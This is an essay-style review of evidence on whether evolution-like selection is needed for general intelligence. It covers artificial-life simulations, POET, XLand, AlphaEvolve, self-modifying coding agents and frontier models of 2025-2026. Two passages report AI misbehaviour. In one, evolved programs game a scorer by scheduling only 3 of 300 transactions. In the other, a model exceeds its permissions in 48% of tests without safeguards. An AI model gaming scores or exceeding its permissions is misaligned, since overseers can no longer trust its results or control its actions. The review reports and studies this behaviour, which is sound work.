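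Stanley, Lehman and Soros think a system for open-ended evolution needs to generate new problems as well as new solutions. Trees were a solution to the problem of survival, and they created an opportunity for giraffes. A search for new ways to walk runs out of interesting results because its solutions don't create new opportunities in this way. But new problems may not be enough. In another experiment, mazes evolved together with the networks that solved them. The three writers imagine that a billion years of this might produce mazes the size of the solar system, and aren't sure this would count as open-ended in the most ambitious sense.

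In *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks*, Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn (2018) point out that it's hard to tell why Tierra in particular stalled. The cause could be the mutations, what programs must do to survive, the environment, or the language Ray wrote the programs in.

Mutation alone can limit complexity. If a program miscopies one instruction in a thousand, it copies itself perfectly 92% of the time when it has 80 instructions, 37% when it has 1,000, and 0.7% when it has 5,000. Beyond some length, errors destroy useful instructions faster than selection can preserve them.

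A fixed task can limit complexity too. Each improvement brings less benefit than the last, so even a tiny constant penalty for complexity eventually outweighs the benefit. Competition can avoid this problem. For example, a plant gets more sunlight by outgrowing its neighbours, however tall they already are. But in Guttenberg's earlier predator-prey simulation, which had no fixed task, organisms still stopped becoming more complex at a level that depended on the mutation rate and the size of the system.

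### Sixty thousand agents without a reward

Modern hardware allows much larger worlds. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute simulated more than 60,000 agents at once, on grids of up to about a million squares (*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, 2025). Each agent's own small neural network controls when it moves, eats, attacks, rests or reproduces. An agent that has gathered enough resources can copy itself with slightly different parameters. There is no reward, and agents change only through mutation between generations.

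The agents need water, energy and "biomass", the material for making offspring. In one typical run, agents without a sense of direction occasionally wandered from the sea onto a beach, couldn't find their way back, and died. Nearly all the biomass gradually ended up on land in their bodies. The agents still in the water ran short of it, and the population went extinct after about 185,000 steps.

In a similar run, Bejjani and colleagues gave the agents a compass. Some evolved to travel inland, collect the biomass and return to the water. By 200,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population survived for the full two million steps. With a compass, agents evolved this behaviour in every run on grids of 256 by 256 squares or larger, but less reliably on smaller ones.

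In other experiments, agents that could see nearby squares spent less time moving and more time eating. They attacked fairly rarely, but made about three kills for every four attacks.

John (2026) reports in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* that Aaron Walsman, who led the study, thinks large populations do better because an early accident is less likely to wipe them out. Walsman doesn't know whether evolving a virtual octopus would take an enormous world or only a small, well-designed one.

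The simulation by Bejjani and colleagues is good evidence that useful behaviour can evolve without a reward, but the behaviour is simple. They deliberately gave the agents no memory, so an agent can't work out how to do something unfamiliar and remember the answer. That rules out general intelligence, however long the simulation runs. People also wrote the rules for what agents can eat, sense and do, so the world is less open than the lack of a reward might suggest.

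### How POET invents obstacle courses

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a system that invents problems while it learns to solve them. The problems are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. To solve a course, it has to reach the end with a score of at least 230. POET works like this:

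1. Start with flat ground and an untrained walker.
2. Mutate courses on which the walker already scores at least 200, for example by widening the gaps or raising the stumps.
3. Try the old course's walker on each new course. Keep the course only if the score is between 50 and 300, so that it is neither too hard nor too easy, and prefer courses that differ from earlier ones.
4. Train a separate walker on each course, using an evolution strategy with 512 random changes per update.
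5. Regularly try the walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the current walker, or would after one training update, a copy of it takes over.
6. Retire the oldest courses when there are more than 20.

Moving a walker from one course to another can help in unexpected ways. In one run of POET, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET added stumps to make a new course, where a copy of this walker kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. The standing walker then replaced the crouching one on the original flat course. After 3,000 more iterations it scored 349, while the crouching walker reached 309 with the same amount of training.

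Wang and colleagues then tested whether walkers could learn the hard courses directly, by training new walkers from scratch on each of several courses that POET had solved. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. These walkers learned to stop before a dangerous obstacle, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling.

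Making the obstacles gradually harder didn't solve the problem either. The walkers began on flat ground and moved through a series of courses leading to the target course, with as much computation as POET had used to solve it. They often succeeded at the easiest of three levels but fell well short at the other two. POET solved no courses at the hardest level when Wang and colleagues switched off transfers between courses.

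At least in this small world, some useful stepping stones were off the direct route to the goal. This result experimentally supports the argument Clune illustrated with the microwave oven. It also supports a limited version of the population claim, since POET keeps many walkers and copies the successful ones into new environments.

However, the comparison favours POET in one respect, because Wang and colleagues chose the targets from courses POET had already solved. They acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. It would be useful to draw hard but solvable courses at random and count how many each method solves.

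The experiment also doesn't compare selection with gradient descent, because both methods it compared used the same evolution strategy. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up, added direct training with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses gradients, and this also failed on the later courses. But POET could in principle train its walkers with PPO too, so the result is evidence for the value of varied courses and transfers, not for evolving the parameters.

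Each walker's network had only about 2,800 parameters and specialised in one course. A single larger network trained on all the courses could use skills learned on one course on the others, without being copied between them.

### XLand and AdA

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents on a much wider range of tasks. Their environment, XLand, is a family of simulated 3D worlds containing movable objects and up to three players. Goals combine simple relations such as being near something, holding it or seeing it. In hide-and-seek, for example, one player's goal is to see a second player, whose goal is to stay out of sight.

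Stooke and colleagues trained a population of agents on tasks that a program changed in response to the agents' results, then used those agents to teach the next generation. The final agent earned some reward on every test task that people could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag it hadn't trained on. Reinforcement learning on a fixed mixture of tasks did not produce this result. Earning some reward is a low standard, but the range of tasks is impressive.

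Its successor AdA is more informative about the population claim. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained AdA by gradient-based reinforcement learning, without the earlier system's population training (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*). A smaller network, trained the same way, guided AdA at the beginning of training.

AdA's tasks have rules that the agent may have to discover. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The agent gets several trials on each task. The world resets after each trial but the agent's memory doesn't, so it can experiment in early trials and use what it learns in later ones.

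Bauer and colleagues combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to get 25 billion training tasks, out of more than 10⁴⁰ that XLand allows. Most random tasks would have been too easy or too hard to teach the agent much. The better of their two methods for choosing tasks estimates the agent's regret, which is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own. For example, an agent that scores 3 when the best possible score is 10 has a regret of 7. Regret is zero if the agent already gets the best possible score or if the task is impossible. In practice the best possible score is unknown, so the method estimates regret from signs such as errors in the agent's predictions.

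The method keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret. At each step it either trains AdA on one of these or draws a new task at random and adds it to the archive if its estimated regret is higher than the lowest there. AdA learned much better this way than from random tasks. The tasks also grew more complex during training, although nothing in the method rewarded complexity.

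This is selection in the narrow sense, but of *tasks*, while gradient descent changes AdA's parameters. A large and changing supply of challenges therefore doesn't require evolutionary selection of the agent, even though the open-environment claim combines the two. XLand is only partly open, because its designers wrote the building blocks and generated the pool of tasks before training began, but nobody had to think of each task separately.

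To measure performance on unseen tasks, Bauer and colleagues set aside 1,000 generated tasks and wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand. They kept AdA's parameters fixed during these tests, so any improvement between trials came from its memory. They compared its scores with those of a version that had trained on the test tasks. On over 80% of the generated tasks, AdA improved with more trials.

People also tried the 30 hand-written tasks, and AdA improved about as quickly as they did. The scores are harder to compare because the human players reported lag. AdA failed a few tasks that people solved. One required using an object as a tool to move another object, which rarely comes up in XLand.

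Gradient descent produced AdA, an agent that learns new tasks in minutes, much as evolution produced animals that learn during their lives. AdA's training took 100 billion steps, over a century of game time, and its new tasks all came from the same kind of world. AdA is still a counterexample to the idea that only evolution can produce an agent that learns.

### Choosing opponents and learning the simulator

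Automatic environment design becomes more complicated when the opponent must also be chosen. Suppose an agent's regret against opponent A is 5 on both of two maps, while against opponent B it is 0 on the first map and 9 on the second. Choosing the opponent and the map separately, each by its average regret, selects A and the second map. That pair gives a regret of 5, while B on the second map gives 9. MAESTRO, a method in Samvelyan's *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), addresses this by keeping a separate collection of difficult environments for each opponent. It trained agents for a laser-tag game and for car racing.

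People still have to program the game. A learned world simulator replaces some of that programming by learning from video to predict what happens next, including how a scene responds to actions. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues proposed using simulators such as DeepMind's Genie to create far larger and more realistic sets of tasks than people could program.

The SIMA 2 experiment tested part of this idea in 2025 with scenes from Genie 3, a later version. The agent's gains carried over to scenery it hadn't practised in. However, the experiment covered a limited set of scenes and tasks, so it doesn't show whether a simulator could keep an agent improving for longer than XLand did.

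### What causes the plateaus?

AdA plateaued after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to both the limited variety of tasks and the size of the network, and they expect that ten times more computation wouldn't have kept AdA open-ended.

The experiments with AdA fit that explanation. Agents did better on unseen tasks when they trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks rather than 200 million, and a larger network gained more from the larger pool. Bauer and colleagues also found that a world with simpler tasks can limit the benefit of a larger network. Enlarging only the world or only the agent may therefore not help for long.

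The choice of tasks could be a separate bottleneck, because an environment can allow the right challenge without the agent ever meeting it in training. XLand allowed AdA's difficult tool task, but training almost never included anything like it.

POET gives clearer evidence that the simulated world was what limited progress. The original version could combine only a few kinds of obstacle, such as stumps and gaps. *Enhanced POET* (Wang and colleagues) instead generated the landscape with small evolving networks, much like those that produce Picbreeder's pictures. Wang and colleagues counted the new courses that each version generated and later solved. The original's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while the enhanced version's was still rising at 60,000.

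Wang and colleagues had also changed the algorithm. The new version measures a course's novelty by how the existing walkers rank on it. A walker that holds one leg up may come last on flat ground but first among tall stumps, so the stumps count as a new kind of challenge. The new version also has a stricter rule for transfers.

But both changes were also tested separately on the old obstacles. The new measure of novelty needed 82% more computation to reach the same variety and difficulty as before, and the new transfer rule needed 20% less. Neither change seems to have extended what POET could eventually do, so the richer landscape is the most likely reason that it kept going. A longer run of the new algorithm on the old obstacles would settle the question.

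Even *Enhanced POET* slowed slightly after 30,000 iterations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to harder courses taking longer to solve, so the limit was computation. They still expect the algorithm to run out of possible courses eventually.

To separate these causes, researchers could take a system that has stalled and change one thing at a time. If it only needs more computation, progress should continue, perhaps slowly, when they run it ten times longer. If the agent is the limit, a larger one should do better in the same world. If the world is the limit, a larger agent should stall at about the same point, and the original agent should start improving again in a richer world. It would also help to know how many solvable tasks the agent has not yet mastered, since it has exhausted its world only if few are left.

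A growing network trained by gradient descent needn't be what limits learning. Guttenberg and colleagues reviewed experiments in which networks for images, speech and language kept improving as the data grew, in some cases over several orders of magnitude, provided the networks were large enough. But the data came from people and the real world, which already contained a great deal to learn, whereas an artificial world has to generate that complexity itself.

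The existing experiments also involve far less computation than evolution. Running 60,000 networks of 20,000 parameters each for two million steps takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, not counting the simulated environment. Training the walkers in one of the original POET runs took at most about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations. A rough estimate for AdA, assuming six operations per parameter per step, is 2 × 10²⁰. Cotra's estimate for evolution is 10⁴¹, at least twenty orders of magnitude more than any of these.

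None of these worlds has produced general intelligence, so they give no direct support to the claim that selection in an open environment is sufficient. But they used so little computation that their failure is only weak evidence against it. A more informative test would be whether new kinds of behaviour keep appearing with each large increase in computation. Bejjani and colleagues have begun this work by showing that foraging and predation evolve more reliably in larger worlds, though neither behaviour comes close to learning an unfamiliar job.

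## Evolutionary search that uses language models

Tierra and POET started from programs with almost no built-in knowledge and changed them at random. A newer method uses a language model to make the changes. The model reads a program that works fairly well and writes a changed version, a test scores the result, and an archive keeps good and varied programs for the model to build on. Since the model learned to program by gradient descent, the method combines gradient descent with evolutionary search. This raises the question of what selection adds once a capable model exists.

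### FunSearch

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch and tried it on the cap set problem. A cap set is a set of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line, counting lines that wrap around the edges. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given n, and nobody knows the maximum size for n greater than six.

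FunSearch searches for the points indirectly, by evolving only the function that sets each point's priority. A short program written by people then adds one point at a time, always choosing the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. To produce a new version of the function, the system gives the language model two earlier versions, the worse one first, and the model writes a third. The archive is divided into separate "islands" of programs. Every four hours, the system clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each cleared island from the best program on a surviving one, which gives stalled searches a new starting point.

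FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. The search took on the order of a million samples from the model, and only four of 140 runs found that set. The method also needs a score that rises gradually. Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving out of reach because it's unclear how to score a half-finished proof.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

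Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, extended the method from one short function to whole files of code. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the results. Each cycle then goes like this:

1. The system draws a parent program from the archive, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the person has provided, such as equations or research papers.
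3. A language model writes a set of edits, each giving some lines to find and the lines to replace them with.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the new program on easy tests, moving on to harder ones only if it does well.
5. The program enters the archive with its scores. The archive favours high scorers but also preserves variety.

The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications. The standard method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case in 7 × 7 = 49. For the next 56 years, until AlphaEvolve, nobody found a method for real or complex numbers that used fewer and still worked when the entries were themselves matrices. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, but a catalogue at the University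 of Lille lists a later variant that doesn't.

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for lists of multiplications by gradient descent, rather than evolving the lists directly. Fifteen mutations improved the program's starting values, error function and other parts. Gradient descent did the numerical search inside the competing programs, and it also trained the model that wrote the mutations.

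The engineering example comes from Google's data centres, where a scheduler assigns jobs to machines. A machine with memory to spare but no processing power left can't take another job, so the memory goes to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved a formula for ranking the machines. If a job would use a fraction c of a machine's free processing power and a fraction m of its free memory, the machine's score is

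−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 GB free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 5 cores and 80 GB free has c = 0.8 and m = 0.2, and scores −5.25. The job therefore goes to the first machine. Placing it on the second would have left 64 GB of memory with only one core to use it.

According to Novikov and colleagues, the formula, which was found by selection among short programs, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google chose it over a network trained by deep reinforcement learning because the formula performed better and engineers could read it.

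### Removing parts of AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues tested what evolution contributed by running a version of their system without it, which repeatedly asked the model to improve the same starting program. This version did clearly worse than the full system for the same share of the computing budget, both on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem (finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one). Results also worsened on both problems when they removed the background information from the prompts, and on matrix multiplication when they used only a small model.

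The archive therefore mattered on these two problems, but so did the model. FunSearch used small models, gained nothing from larger ones, and needed millions of samples, whereas AlphaEvolve benefits from stronger models and needs only thousands. Better-informed mutations seem to have made most of the trials unnecessary, as one would expect if the mutations have become less blind in Campbell's sense.

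### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent is a language model together with the program that gives it instructions and tools. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu, Clune and colleagues (2025) let coding agents rewrite their own programs. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin version makes changes without such a proof and then tests whether they helped.

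The system picks a parent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children. The parent reads records of its attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. The resulting child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The underlying language model stays frozen.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves finer editing tools and had begun to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

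Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot sample (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| No archive: always modify the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| No self-modification: the starting agent writes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always modify the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
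| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |

The version without an archive hardly selects, because it keeps the latest agent, good or bad, as long as that agent can still edit code. Always branching from the best agent so far closes about two-thirds of the gap between that version and the full system. The rest of the improvement apparently comes from also branching from weaker agents. The agent that scored best on SWE-bench has two ancestors that scored worse than their parents.

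This is good evidence that a varied archive helps, but the scores are noisy. The best agent's score fell from 38.0% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, while the starting agent's barely changed. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores selects partly for luck. The other versions probably benefited from luck too, but the full system led them by only eight or ten points, and chance alone typically moves a score on 50 tasks by six or seven. The full system averaged 40.7% over three Polyglot runs, which makes its lead more believable.

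How much the evolved code helps depends on the model and the benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the original model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%, so improving the code around a model can help more than upgrading the model. But the agent evolved on Polyglot raised two Claude models' scores on that benchmark by little more than a point.

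People also wrote the rule for choosing parents, and the agents can't change it. Successors change this part of the design. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive whole family lines are. Hyperagents lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

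### Evolution against repeated sampling

None of the versions in the table simply makes 80 independent attempts to improve the starting agent. Such repeated sampling is still selection in the narrow sense, but no candidate inherits anything from another. Comparing it with evolutionary search would therefore test the population claim but not the trial claim.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simpler methods. They tested each method on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second method, which shows the model a few randomly chosen earlier programs that ran successfully, without favouring high scorers, did so on six. Both simple methods also beat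 ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation problems when each method wrote 50 programs. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, so any single result on those problems may be due to luck.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that earlier comparisons had favoured evolution partly because it received roughly six times the computation. Researchers usually allow evolutionary search and independent fresh attempts the same number of programs. But an evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs, so each new one uses about 16,000 to 39,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for a fresh attempt.

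Oved and colleagues reanalysed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods with GPT-5 mini, and then repeated the comparison with other models. These are evolution's advantages over plain sampling at equal token cost, after removing programs that cheated:

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
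| Planning data broadcasts | −1% to 5% | 53% to 59% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Scheduling database transactions | 2% to 4% | 15% to 25% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Scheduling language-model requests | About 0% | 6% to 15% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think evolution does well on this problem because edits to a good program keep improving it for a long time, whereas on the other tasks a fresh attempt with GPT-5 mini is nearly as good. The Gemini results complicate this explanation, since evolution had almost no advantage on the broadcast task with one model but an advantage of more than 50% with another.

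The small margins may also understate evolution's value. Sampling had nearly stopped improving by the end of the comparison, while evolution was still improving, so a larger budget might widen the gap. In mathematics, a gain of a few per cent can also be the goal, such as going from 49 multiplications to 48, a 2% improvement.

Rankings among the evolutionary methods are also unreliable. In an earlier paper, *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that the method ranked last on the broadcast task with one run ranked first with forty.

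These searches waste some of their computation. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined 121 runs and found that about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines the same run had deleted earlier. On mathematical problems, tuning the numerical settings of one program from the middle of a run often matched or beat the run's final result.

Simpler ways of building on earlier work may provide much of the benefit. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses no archive and repeatedly samples edits to the best solution so far. It reports a record circle packing. However, the Darwin Gödel Machine did worse when it always modified its best agent. The agent in *The Little Scientist* (2026) predicts why a change should help, then studies the cases where it failed. It reached a top-ranked result with 2,100 model calls, while one of FunSearch's constructions took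 two million programs. The problems were different and the models probably were too, so this gap is weak evidence about the methods alone.

Building new candidates from earlier ones seems to help when good solutions take many steps, and an archive of varied ancestors sometimes helps further. This supports the population claim only in the sense that populations can make search more efficient on certain problems. The population also consists of programs, while the general ability to read code, understand a problem and suggest a sensible change belongs to a single model trained by gradient descent. The trial claim has more support, because even the simplest of these methods tests many candidates. However, OpenAI's model produced most of its October 2026 mathematics from single prompts.

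### Who sets the problem

In all these systems, people choose the problem and decide how to score solutions, and these choices can matter more than the search. AlphaEvolve had lowered one mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. Gideoni and colleagues call existing systems "confined" in their open-endedness because the systems can't change the part of the problem that matters most. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts spending many months finding constraints and scores to guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

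A fixed score can also reward cheating. In the transaction task that Oved and colleagues studied, the best program appeared to score five times as high as plain sampling, but it had scheduled only three of the 300 transactions, and the scorer hadn't checked for the rest. Selection then spread the trick, and in one run the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it. Once the researchers required programs to schedule every transaction, the search method's advantage over plain sampling dropped to 2%.

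Supporters of the open-environment claim can fairly point out that nature has no written score standing in for survival, so an organism has no scorer to fool. Searches in closed environments still produced new mathematics, because checking a cap set or a multiplication method is easy and leaves little room for cheating. But they haven't produced a more general learner, since each search ends with a program for one problem or, at best, a better coding agent around the same model. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, as POET did with its obstacle courses, and letting agents rewrite the training of the model itself. They left out the second change, which would mean running gradient descent again inside the evolutionary loop, because training models takes so much computation.

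## How the leading AI systems of 2025 and 2026 were made

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine evolve programs, but gradient descent had already trained the language models that write them. If general intelligence requires evolution-like selection, that selection should appear in how those models were made. Companies keep most of the details secret, but the main stages are well known. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend).

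### From predicting text to earning rewards

Selection happens before pretraining, when developers choose the training text, rather than through competition between networks during pretraining. Developers often train small models on different mixtures of text, then train the large model on the mixture that worked best.

Next comes reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. GRPO, the method from the fine-tuning experiments, is a convenient example. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. A correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation:

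- correct attempt: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Gradient descent then changes the probability of the words in each attempt in proportion to these numbers. Suppose both correct attempts began by factoring an equation and all six wrong ones began by expanding it, and the model had given these openings probabilities of 25% and 75%. If each opening has its own adjustable score, the average gradient over the eight attempts is +0.433 for factoring and −0.433 for expanding. A step size of 0.5 then multiplies the odds of factoring by e^0.433, or 1.54, and raises its probability from 25% to 34%.

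This is selection in the narrow sense, and close to what the replicator equation describes. But the attempts leave no descendants. The system discards all eight and keeps one slightly changed network, which may also be more likely to factor new equations.

The method also depends on what the model could do beforehand, because eight attempts teach it nothing unless they include both a success and a failure:

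| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that eight attempts include a success and a failure |
|---|---|
| 25% | 90% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% |
| One in a million | 0.0008% |

A network with random parameters would almost never write a correct solution to a hard problem, so it would have nothing to learn from. Pretraining raises the chance of success enough for the network to learn from trials.

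### The models that nobody reports

Developers also select among finished networks. In *Post-Selections in AI and How to Avoid Them* (2021), Juyang Weng complained that researchers train several networks from different random starting values and report only the luckiest. The published score then makes the method look better than it is, and nobody counts the resources used to train the discarded networks.

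The complaint is fair, but the gain from luck is limited. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 networks will typically score about 1.9 standard deviations above average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. If the standard deviation is one point, training 80 more networks adds about 0.6 points. Training that many of the largest models would also be extremely expensive. Developers can instead compare settings on small models and make far fewer large runs.

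Picking one training run out of a thousand provides about ten bits of information, roughly what pretraining could get from three or four words. This figure understates what people contribute, because one good design choice can decide whether a network learns at all. Engineers also carry successful choices over to the next model, so a series like GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 somewhat resembles a lineage. But engineers usually have a reason for each change, and they can improve a design without keeping a breeding population of models.

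Weng would rather write the equivalent of a genome by hand than evolve one, because evolving it takes too many resources. Weng adds that genetic algorithms often also have a selection problem, because they train on their test data.

Developers make the last selection just before release. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would exceed their permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026), the company later abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Such decisions affect which model the public gets without making any model more intelligent.

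### Results from unreleased models

After a model is released, customers give it tasks that its designers did not choose, and some of the resulting data is used in later training. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate" among the training data for GPT-5.2 and the company's other models. This cycle of release and retraining is probably the closest that current practice comes to selection in an open environment.

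In October 2026, two unreleased models did a great deal that was new, which would be unexpected if a model itself had to go through evolution-like selection over many trials in open environments to become capable.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) introduced a large set of an internal model's results on open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the 722 papers fall into 372 groups and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or advanced roughly 9% of them. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

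The number of failures matters for the reason Weng gives. When OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the work of an early internal version of Astra, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that there was no word on how many other problems went unsolved. The October figure gives that number for the later release.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In 3-SAT, a computer has to decide whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis held that even the best method's exponent would be some fixed fraction of n, but the new algorithm's exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows. The algorithm also counts the solutions. An internal Claude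 model found the core of the algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input, though researchers later helped with the presentation.

So a model can make discoveries before it is released. But these models had indirect contact with the world, because their developers had already released several generations of models and could use what they learned from them. Users had shown where models fail, and customers' work had suggested tasks worth training on. People had also posted a lot of the earlier models' output online, where the next pretraining run might collect it.

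A company could measure this contribution by training the same model twice, once without anything derived from users of earlier models. The difference would probably be small in mathematics, since the users didn't have the missing proofs. It could be much larger in office work, where much of the difficulty is finding out what people want.

### Trial and error while the model works

What models do after training better supports the claim that general intelligence requires many trials. An unreleased Claude found a new lower bound while working on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Anthropic, a staff member who isn't a mathematician asked the model to attempt the hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and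 reviewed one another's arguments. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens.

This closely resembles Popper's conjectures and refutations. The model had to guess because nobody knew the answer, and it had ways to find out when a guess was wrong. Giving models more time for such work has helped for a while. An OpenAI researcher told Scientific American about "surprising gains" when a model that competed in mathematics could think for hours instead of minutes.

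But the subagents didn't reproduce, and the 650 failures didn't have to change any of the model's parameters, because the model could carry what it learned from one attempt to the next through its notes and messages. It made the discovery by trial and error, using an ability to propose sensible ideas and recognise bad ones that came from training.

### Astra on unfamiliar games

Proving theorems is narrow work, but general intelligence by definition requires learning a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. The ARC Prize organisation designed its ARC-AGI-3 test to measure this ability. A player enters a simple turn-based game without instructions and has to work out the controls, rules and goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that, earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

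ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two setups. In the standard one, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Astra's scores also depended on how much reasoning the tester allowed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup (%) | Reasoning preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|
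| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Keeping its earlier reasoning helped Astra far more than thinking harder about each move.

ARC Prize also compared Astra's number of actions with a human median. It had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median for each level from those who completed it. With its reasoning preserved and effort at the maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and on average it used about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure, because it thought an AI might solve the games but need much more exploration.

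This is a better measure here than the score because it counts how much experience a player needs to learn something new, which is where evolution seemed most likely to have given people an advantage. On these games, a model made by pretraining and reinforcement learning needed less experience than the typical person. That earlier training took an enormous number of trials and examples, as did human evolution.

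Astra's record scores on ARC-AGI-3 are partly due to how people set up the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how preserving reasoning and condensing conversations had already greatly improved the results of GPT-5.6 Sol. Live Science reports that independent researchers and benchmark creators attribute Astra's scores to heavily optimised prompts. Prompts can't be the whole explanation, because Astra still scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models. Letting a model remember its own reasoning also gives it little unfair advantage, since human players remember theirs. A more serious doubt is whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games, which would make the test games less unfamiliar than they look.

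### Is it general intelligence?
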